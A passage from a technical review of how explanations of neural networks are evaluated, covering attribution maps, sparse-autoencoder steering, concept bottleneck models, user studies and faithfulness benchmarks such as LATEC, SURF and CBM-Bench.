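To test the gradient methods, Wu and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect each concept from Gemma's internal vectors. They then scored each token by the absolute size of the classifier's gradients, or of its Integrated Gradients attributions, and used the highest token score for the whole text. This tested whether the size of a gradient shows that a concept is present, not which words influenced Gemma's answers.

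Saturation could explain the low scores. If the classifier's output is a sigmoid probability p, its slope is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.16 when p is 0.2. A text that clearly contains the concept could then score lower than one that does not. The AUC of 0.246 is well below chance, which fits this explanation. Reversing the scores would give 0.754, higher than the sparse autoencoder's 0.695. Since the calculation also discards the signs of the attributions, the benchmark is not a good reason to prefer probes to gradients for explaining a prediction.

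### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the steering results. They suspected that the dictionary entries had poor labels, so they labeled entries with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each entry and tag, they measured how well the entry's activity predicted the tag. They then removed rare tags and entries with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

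With these labels, sparse autoencoders steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and had scored about 0.6 in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting the model for the topic. The researchers also tested 100 random entries with their original descriptions and got results close to those of Wu and colleagues, which supports the idea that the labels were a large part of the problem.

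The new result covers selected matches rather than a fixed list of concepts, so it estimates what the best entries can do. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so part of the improvement may come from easier concepts. The researchers also used more answers to choose the steering strength, and chose it separately for each entry.

Their more interesting finding is that filtering entries for an effect on the output made little difference. Unlike the linear probes, entries that were active on posts about a topic usually also made the model write about it, even when they hadn't been selected for that effect.

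Jørgensen and Hansen also question the automatic judge, which sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that was plainly about the topic. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than a language model did, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favored one steering method over another.

### Concepts without names

Steering tests show how a direction affects a model, but not whether an explanation helps a person. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 user study in which attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. They also describe a 2020 study in which maps from relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

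Sixt and colleagues tested whether two more elaborate explanations were better than looking at examples. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's legs point inward and Stretchy's outward, with some ambiguous cases in between. Among these, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the position of the legs, while the background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

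The researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured the network's response. Changing the legs reversed 42 percent of predictions, changing the color 7 percent, changing the shape of the blocks 3.9 percent, and bending the animal 3.6 percent. The study counted shape as relevant but not bending, because changing the shape usually pushed the logit in a consistent direction and bending did not.

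Each participant saw one of three explanations:

- The image grid contained 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's logit.
- The counterfactuals showed how a picture would have to change to raise or lower the logit. The network was invertible, meaning that it could turn any embedding z back into a picture. The researchers moved z along the classifier's weight vector w and converted z + αw into a new picture.
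- The concepts were directions that an algorithm had found in a middle layer. Each appeared as a row of example pictures with the corresponding regions highlighted, but without a name.

Participants then decided whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded 48 whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

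| Attribute | Relevant? | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Color | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of blocks | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

People given the concepts did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. About 81 percent of them thought the background was relevant, compared with 46 percent for the legs, which mattered most. Their written answers suggest they did badly because many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting usually covered the whole animal. An animal's color, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so people could not tell from a highlighted region which of them was relevant.

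This is strong evidence against unnamed concepts in that form, but it is little evidence about a list of named concepts such as "red wing patch". These explanations had much the same weakness as an attribution map. Sixt and colleagues did not test attribution maps, though they expected the maps to have trouble with overlapping features too.

The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the image grid overall. They helped people discover the roles of legs and color, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this to mean that the background mattered. Even a change that is faithful to the network's embedding can mislead people who cannot judge how large a change must be to matter.

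### Combining Integrated Gradients with TCAV

Schrouff and colleagues combined the two kinds of explanation instead of choosing between them. Their method, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, applies the path of Integrated Gradients to a layer's vectors, from a baseline a′ to the image's own vector a. If v is the concept direction and h is the probability of the class, the score is

score = (a − a′)·v × average of ∇h·v along the path

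Averaging along the path reduces TCAV's saturation problem. It gives a score for one named concept in one image, and the researchers can average these scores over a class. On the images of bars, the new score for color was close to zero in the network that classified orientations.

The formula is simpler if the baseline is the same image with some of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv. The score is then h(a) − h(a′), the drop in probability caused by the removal. If the probability of "zebra" is 0.9 for the image and 0.3 for the baseline, the score for "striped" is 0.6. In general, the method does not satisfy completeness.

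The researchers then asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group had only basic information about the classifier and got 69 percent right. A second group also saw the average scores of six concepts for the zebra class and got 65 percent right. A third group saw the concept scores for each picture as well and got 82 percent right. People in the third group also agreed with one another much more in their predictions.

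The third group may have done better partly because the scores revealed the answer. With the simplified baseline above, the score cannot exceed the probability of the class. A user who sees 0.6 for "striped" can tell that the probability of "zebra" is at least 0.6, which makes it the top prediction. The limit does not hold exactly for other baselines, but scores still tend to be near zero when the classifier detects no zebra. In one question, about a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the concept scores were zero and the classifier did not predict "zebra", so a user could answer correctly without understanding the role of any concept.

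The study had no group with ordinary attribution maps, so it cannot show whether named concepts are more useful than highlighted pixels. It does show that an explanation's scope matters. Average scores for a class did not help people predict individual pictures, which Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge might be expected because the task was about single images. In the dog-breed study, people had to judge the whole model, and class-wide scores suit that task better than maps of single photographs.

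### How many concepts people can use

Naming the concepts does not help if there are too many to read. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 125 people recruited online. Participants had to identify which of an explanation's concepts appeared in an image. On average, they recognized 72 percent of the concepts when the explanation used 8, and 57 percent when it used 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts, and the researchers recommend 32 as an upper limit.

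The limit is approximate. Recognition was already imperfect with eight concepts, and the preferred maximum might be different for experts, who know the vocabulary and have more reason to study the list. For example, an ornithologist may be able to handle more bird attributes than an online participant can handle bedroom objects. But the result is still a serious problem for many existing explanations, including the original bird model, which uses 112 attributes.

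Even short lists of concepts helped only modestly. People predicted the model's output correctly 65 percent of the time with explanations of eight concepts and 60 percent of the time with explanations that used example images. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts had little or no advantage. They also cite research in which people preferred concepts to heat maps and examples because concepts resembled human reasoning. That preference is evidence that concept explanations are plausible, but they did not help people predict the model's output much better in this experiment.

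Some newer models, such as Steerling-8B and the one from Schrodi and colleagues, already keep the number of active concepts low, though many of those concepts have no names. A designer could also display only the largest contributions. That would make the explanation easier to read, but it would be faithful only if the omitted contributions added up to very little.

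## Measurements on real images, where the right answer is unknown

Ordinary photographs have no answer key for attribution maps, so researchers usually change the photograph and record how the output responds.

### Deletion and insertion scores

To calculate a deletion score, a researcher ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value such as gray, and runs the network again. The researcher continues down the ranking until every pixel is replaced, then plots the class probability against the share of pixels replaced. The score is the area under this curve. A small area counts as good because it means the probability fell soon after the top-ranked pixels were replaced. An insertion score starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area counts as good.

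In this made-up example, two maps of the same photograph produce these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Map B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |

Map A has the better score, perhaps because it marks the evidence the network was using. But the probability may also have dropped because a photograph full of gray holes looks unlike anything in the training data. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Filling a region with zeros or a flat color creates artificial edges around it, and these edges distort the network's internal vectors. For convolutional networks, *ConEx* instead passes the mask through the network along with the picture and keeps only the activations that come from unmasked pixels.

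The replacement color also affects which maps a test favors. The earlier made-up classifier has a logit of 3p − 2b, where p is the brightness of the shoulder patch and b is the brightness of the body. For a blackbird with p = 1 and b = 0, if removed pixels turn black, removing the patch lowers the logit from 3 to 0, while removing the body changes nothing. If they turn white, removing the patch changes nothing, while removing the body lowers the logit to 1. A test that uses black therefore favors maps that mark the patch, such as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, while one that uses white favors maps that mark the body.

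### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Researchers have proposed many variations on these scores. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness (how little a map changes when the input changes slightly) and three complexity (how few pixels share most of the attribution). The images are everyday photographs, aerial scenes and retinal scans, with three networks for each. The benchmark also covers three-dimensional scans and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

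For each metric, the researchers combined the scores across datasets and networks and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 17. The table gives some of the faithfulness results for images:

| Method | Deletion rank | Insertion rank | Average of 11 ranks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Input × gradient | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
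| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Plain gradient | 9 | 15 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 11 | 14 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients average DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients over several baselines, so they depend less on any single one.

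The standard deviations measure how much a method's rank varies across metrics. Guided backpropagation's ranks varied slightly more than ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, which would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. It came first on two faithfulness metrics and last on another, so someone who used only one of these metrics could have called it the best method or the worst.

Klein and colleagues also tested, for each method, dataset and network, whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. For the faithfulness metrics, the ranks did so in 44 percent of cases on average. The figure was 100 percent for Expected Gradients, 56 percent for Grad-CAM, 33 percent for Integrated Gradients and zero for occlusion. The choice of network or dataset had little effect on overall disagreement.

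Metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues doubt the complexity rankings, even though the three complexity metrics agreed in every case. These metrics treat every pixel separately, so they score a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region. They therefore ranked Grad-CAM as more complex than methods whose maps look much noisier.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranked well for both faithfulness and robustness. The recommendation is safest for images and three-dimensional scans. On point clouds, Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. They also found that SmoothGrad's averaging made maps more concentrated but did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. Their benchmark only compares methods with one another, so even the top-ranked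 method could be unfaithful.

### Deletion scores for concepts

Researchers also use deletion to test explanations made of concepts. Several methods discover concepts without labels by finding a few directions in a trained network's last layer for each class and scoring each direction's importance. To test such an explanation, researchers gray out the parts of the image that show the most important concept, or set the concept's value to zero, and measure how much the prediction worsens.

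Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons to distrust these scores. First, it is unclear how to remove one concept completely without affecting the others, since a value of zero need not mean the concept is absent. Second, the altered picture or vector may be unlike any real one, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. They cite an attack in which researchers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs to hide the undesirable features it used on real ones.

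They propose a measure called SURF, for Surrogate Faithfulness, that leaves the input alone. It tries to reproduce the network's logits from what the explanation shows the user:

estimated logit = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concept values for one picture, and the α's are the importances for one class. SURF compares the estimated logits with the network's real logits for every class. It also turns both sets into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the error is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2.

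To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja needed explanations whose relative quality they knew. They used a network's own final weights as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the directions as well. The table gives the probability error for SURF and for measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP:

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
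|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The ICE measure does not use the importances, so it cannot detect that they are random. The ConceptSHAP measure trains an extra network to turn concepts back into vectors, and it gave the random explanation the best score of the three.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven concept discovery methods, with five concepts per class. On a set of object photographs, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195. ICE had an error of 0.628, although its estimates gave the same top class as the network 98.9 percent of the time. CRAFT's estimates matched the network's top class 90.6 percent of the time, but its error of 0.878 was nearly as high as a random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Adding more concepts helped some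 methods, but others barely improved or got worse.

This conclusion depends partly on how SURF handles scale. Suppose an explanation gets the relative importance of every concept right but doubles all the numbers. Logits of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, so the probability of the first class rises from 0.73 to 0.88 and the SURF error is 0.15, even though the explanation would not mislead a user who only wanted to know which concepts mattered most. SURF also requires an explanation to work for every class, while most of these methods look for each class's directions only in pictures of that class. SURF is a sound test of whether a user could reconstruct the network's output by adding up the listed concepts, which is a stricter standard than ranking them correctly. It applies only to a network's last layer.

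Kumar and Ahuja exempt models with built-in explanations from such tests because the explanation is the model itself. In a concept bottleneck model, that reason applies only to the step from concepts to label, so the step from pixels to concepts still needs testing.

### Attribution maps of single concepts

An attribution method can explain a concept value just as it explains a class score, by differentiating the value of "red wing patch" with respect to the pixels. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used such attribution maps to check whether concept bottleneck models learned the intended concepts.

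They began with a test that needs no map. They trained models to grade knee X-rays from one concept at a time and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean square error in the grade:

| Concept | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
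| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

For every concept, the joint model's version gave a lower error than the true value. For concept 10, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model's version, which is almost as low as with all ten concepts. The improvement comes from leakage. The sequential model's version also gave a lower error than the true value for nine concepts, but the difference was at most 0.09.

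For the bird models, the researchers looked at maps of individual concepts. In both the joint and the independent model, none of three gradient methods highlighted the bird's legs for "leg color". Integrated Gradients highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern". Leakage cannot explain the independent model's maps, because the label loss never affected its concept predictor. A more likely cause is the species-wide attribute labels, which let the model predict leg color from any part of the bird that identified the species.

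The evidence consists of example pictures without a score. Margeloiu and colleagues also acknowledge that existing attribution methods may be unsuitable for bottlenecks.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, found a similar problem in post-hoc concept bottleneck models that classify birds. They ranked the concepts for each photograph by value times weight, and in many cases even the top-ranked concepts were absent from the photograph. When a concept was present, its map often covered the whole bird or the wrong part.

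### A reply with playing cards

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the bird labels were the cause. They generated pictures of three playing cards, using the individual cards as concepts and naming the poker hand as the task. They labelled a concept "present" only if its card was visible, so the labels were always accurate.

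The dataset had three versions, each with 10,000 pictures. In one, the cards were drawn at random from all 52. In another, they were chosen to make each type of hand equally common. In the third, each type of hand always had the same three cards, much as every bird of a species has the same attributes, and only 11 different cards appeared.

All the concept bottleneck models identified more than 99.9 percent of the cards correctly. The researchers then used relevance propagation to make a map for each concept and measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the right one. An even split would give 33 percent. In the two versions with varied hands, the share was between 70 and 80 percent for most concepts. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, the share was between 30 and 40 percent.

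With fixed hands, most maps missed the right card. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which. The maps were correct for the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appeared in two different hands. The five of clubs also scored well, but this was misleading because the maps for other cards in the same hand highlighted it too.

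The experiment is good evidence that a bottleneck can learn to use the right part of the image when concepts appear in many combinations. It also shows that accurate labels are not enough, because the labels were just as accurate in the version that failed. Furby and colleagues plausibly conclude that label accuracy matters too, but they did not test this separately by adding wrong labels to the varied hands.

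Their results for real chest X-rays were mixed. They trained models with 13 concepts, such as "fracture" and "pleural effusion", and compared the maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. The maps for different concepts highlighted different areas when each X-ray had its own labels, but looked nearly the same when all the X-rays in a class had the same labels. Even the best concepts had, on average, less than 40 percent of their positive relevance inside the outlined region. The models with individual labels predicted only 75 percent of the concepts correctly, so some of their maps explained wrong predictions.

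### Accurate concepts and weak grounding

*CBM-Bench* applies this kind of test to six designs of concept bottleneck model. Alshami and colleagues trained each design three times on photographs of birds and on two datasets of labeled object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Their measure of grounding is the share of a concept's positive attribution that falls inside an annotated region:

grounding = positive attribution inside the region / all positive attribution

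A score of 1 means that all the positive attribution is inside the region. The bird results, with maps from Grad-CAM, were:

| Model | Concepts passed on as | Concepts correct | Species correct | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Soft | 95% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Concept embedding | Soft | 96% | 73% | 0.40 |
| Minimal | Soft | 72% | 74% | 0.26 |
| Autoregressive | Hard | 96% | 72% | 0.38 |
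| Stochastic, amortized | Hard | 96% | 73% | 0.37 |
| Stochastic, global | Hard | 96% | 73% | 0.34 |

Five of the six models predicted 95 or 96 percent of the concepts correctly, but most of the attribution fell outside the annotated region. The regions for birds appear to outline the whole animal, since the paper lists their sizes by species and not by concept. If so, the models did badly even on a lenient test, in which a map for "wing pattern" that covered the entire bird would get a perfect score.

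The scores also depend heavily on the attribution method. The table shows the range across the six models:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

Guided Grad-CAM's higher scores for birds are not good evidence of better grounding, because its guided backpropagation component can outline the bird even in a network with random weights.

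The low scores for object parts partly reflect how small the parts are. Given the average part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list, a map that spread attribution evenly over the image would score about 0.07 on PartImageNet and 0.05 on Pascal-Part. The Grad-CAM maps were therefore better than an even spread on PartImageNet but hardly better on Pascal-Part.

The attribution method can change which model looks best. On birds, the model rankings from Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of 0.54, while the ranking from input times gradient was uncorrelated with either (−0.03). On Pascal-Part, the first two rankings were closely correlated (0.94), but input times gradient tended to reverse their order. With six models these correlations are imprecise, but they are a reason not to choose a model by its grounding score from one method. The finding that grounding is weak on the two part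 datasets is more secure, because all three methods support it.

### Leakage and purity

The benchmark measures leakage for each concept by comparing the predicted value c with the true value c*:

leakage = max(0, [I(c; y) − I(c*; y)] / H(y))

I is the information that the value gives about the label y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. Suppose four species are equally common, so H(y) is 2 bits, and two of them have a red patch. The true value gives 1 bit. If a soft value differs slightly for each species, it gives 2 bits, and the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

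Hard models had almost no leakage, while soft models leaked on all three datasets, especially the two with object parts. The result for hard models partly follows from how leakage is measured, because a yes-or-no value that matches the truth 96 percent of the time will usually contain about as much information about the label as the truth does. The formula also examines one concept at a time, so it can miss a code spread over several concepts.

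Purity measures whether each true concept corresponds to only one predicted concept. For each true concept, Alshami and colleagues score how closely every predicted concept agrees with it, where 1 is a perfect match, and subtract the second-best score from the best. Hard models were purer than soft ones on every dataset, and all the models were less pure on object parts than on birds.

Rare concepts could account for some of that difference. The agreement score is 1/(1 + V), where V is the sum of the uncertainties that remain about each value once the other is known. For two unrelated concepts that are each present in half the pictures, V is 2 bits and the agreement is 0.33, so a perfect predictor has a purity of 0.67. If each is present in only 2 percent of pictures, V is about 0.28 bits and the agreement is 0.78, because both concepts are nearly always absent. A perfect predictor would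 then have a purity of only 0.22.

The benchmark also applies the deletion test to concepts instead of pixels. The researchers set the most influential concepts to zero one at a time and measured the area under the accuracy curve. On birds, the area was 0.10 for the standard model, 0.07 to 0.09 for the hard models and 0.47 for the concept embedding model. Zero may not be a neutral value for every design, but the large difference suggests that a short list of top concepts explains less of a concept embedding model's prediction, because the evidence is spread over many vectors.

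### When the concept list is too short

On birds, hard models were about as accurate as soft ones. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many of them, such as "bird wing", are common to several classes. The results there were very different:

| Model | Concepts correct | Classes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard models | 98% | 9–10% |
| Classifier given the true concepts | 100% | about 12% |
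| Soft models | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 77% |

The hard models did almost as well as their concepts allowed. The soft models were about 60 percentage points more accurate than a classifier with the true concepts, so most of their accuracy must come from leakage. A user who read a soft model's list of correct concepts would learn very little about why it gave its answer. With hard values, the list would accurately explain the model's answer, but that answer would usually be wrong. Adding concepts that distinguish the classes would address the cause but would require more labeling.

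### Birds with one attribute changed

Alshami and colleagues also used *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), a test that does not depend on attribution maps. It consists of generated bird pictures in which a new attribute replaces one typical of the species. A model that detects attributes should report the new one and not the old one. People recognized the new attribute 94.0 percent of the time and correctly rejected the old one 96.8 percent of the time. The best concept bottleneck model in the original SUB study recognized the new attribute only 45.7 percent of the time.

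The six models in *CBM-Bench* did worse still. They predicted the new attribute in 28 to 34 percent of the pictures and the old one in 39 to 50 percent, so each model predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. One would expect this from a model that recognizes the species and then predicts the attributes that species usually has. Some of the errors may also arise because the generated pictures differ from photographs in ways that affect networks more than people.

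On ordinary photographs, people agreed with the dataset's attribute labels 82.5 percent of the time, while the best models agreed up to 96.7 percent of the time. This is probably because the labels describe the species rather than the particular photograph.

### Is the fault in the map or in the model?

A concept map can be poor because the concept predictor relies on the wrong part of the image, or because the attribution method fails to show what the predictor relies on. Researchers who judge bottleneck models by their maps assume that the maps are faithful, which is in doubt.

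Some low scores must come from the maps. In the ResNet-50 networks of *CBM-Bench*, Grad-CAM's grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers about 2 percent of the picture. About half of the Pascal-Part concepts are smaller than that on average, and an eyebrow covers only about 0.1 percent. Even if a model detected the eyebrow perfectly and its map filled only the correct cell, the grounding score would be about 0.05. Input times gradient scores every pixel separately and did no better, but it was also one of the weakest methods in tests with known answers.

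Changing the picture provides evidence that does not depend on a map. Raman and colleagues took this approach with drawn shapes. Comparing the concept's response with its map can narrow down the cause:

| Map highlights | Changing the concept's own region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The right region | Changes the concept value | The map and the model are both sound |
| Another region | Changes the concept value | The map misses evidence that the model uses |
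| Another region | Has no effect | The model relies on other evidence |
| The right region | Has no effect | The map is misleading, or the model has other evidence to fall back on |

The researcher should also change the rest of the picture, because a model can respond to the right region and still depend on others. Alshami and colleagues avoided tests that cover regions of the image, because covering them creates artifacts. Replacing an attribute with another realistic one, as in *SUB*, creates fewer artifacts but requires a good image generator.

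For birds, these checks suggest that the problem is in the concept predictors. The models failed when the attributes changed, and that result does not depend on the maps. Margeloiu and colleagues' maps of "leg color" were therefore probably accurate in showing that the model did not use the legs. There is no comparable test for object parts, so the low grounding scores could come from either the predictors or the maps.

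Another check, used in the playing-card experiment, is to keep the attribution method and change the training data. Relevance propagation found the right card when the hands varied, so the method can work on that kind of network. Its failure with fixed hands therefore probably reflects what the model learned. Randomizing the predictor's weights is a weaker check, because a map can pass it and still be wrong.

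A check on one concept may not apply to another. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks the image regions relevant to a medical concept and measures how the concept's value changes. Its results varied between concepts such as lesions and blood vessels, and neither of the two kinds of model it tested was more faithful for every concept.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, instead build the maps into the model. They train a bottleneck that produces a map for each concept and uses these maps to compute the concept values. On photographs with outlined attributes, they compared its maps with Grad-CAM maps of other bottlenecks. On the usual measure of overlap, its maps scored 16.2 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for the best competitor and 6.2 percent or less for post-hoc models. On a measure that penalizes only attribution outside the outlined region, its maps scored highest at 44.6 percent,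 compared with 39.3 percent for the next best model.

In the same study, the ranking of the models depended on the score. The post-hoc models did best on average drop, although their maps overlapped least with the outlined attributes. A map scores well on average drop if it keeps the prediction intact, so a map that highlights almost everything does well. The comparison also changes both the model and the source of the map, so a higher score could come from either. Comparing built-in and Grad-CAM maps of the same model would separate the two effects.
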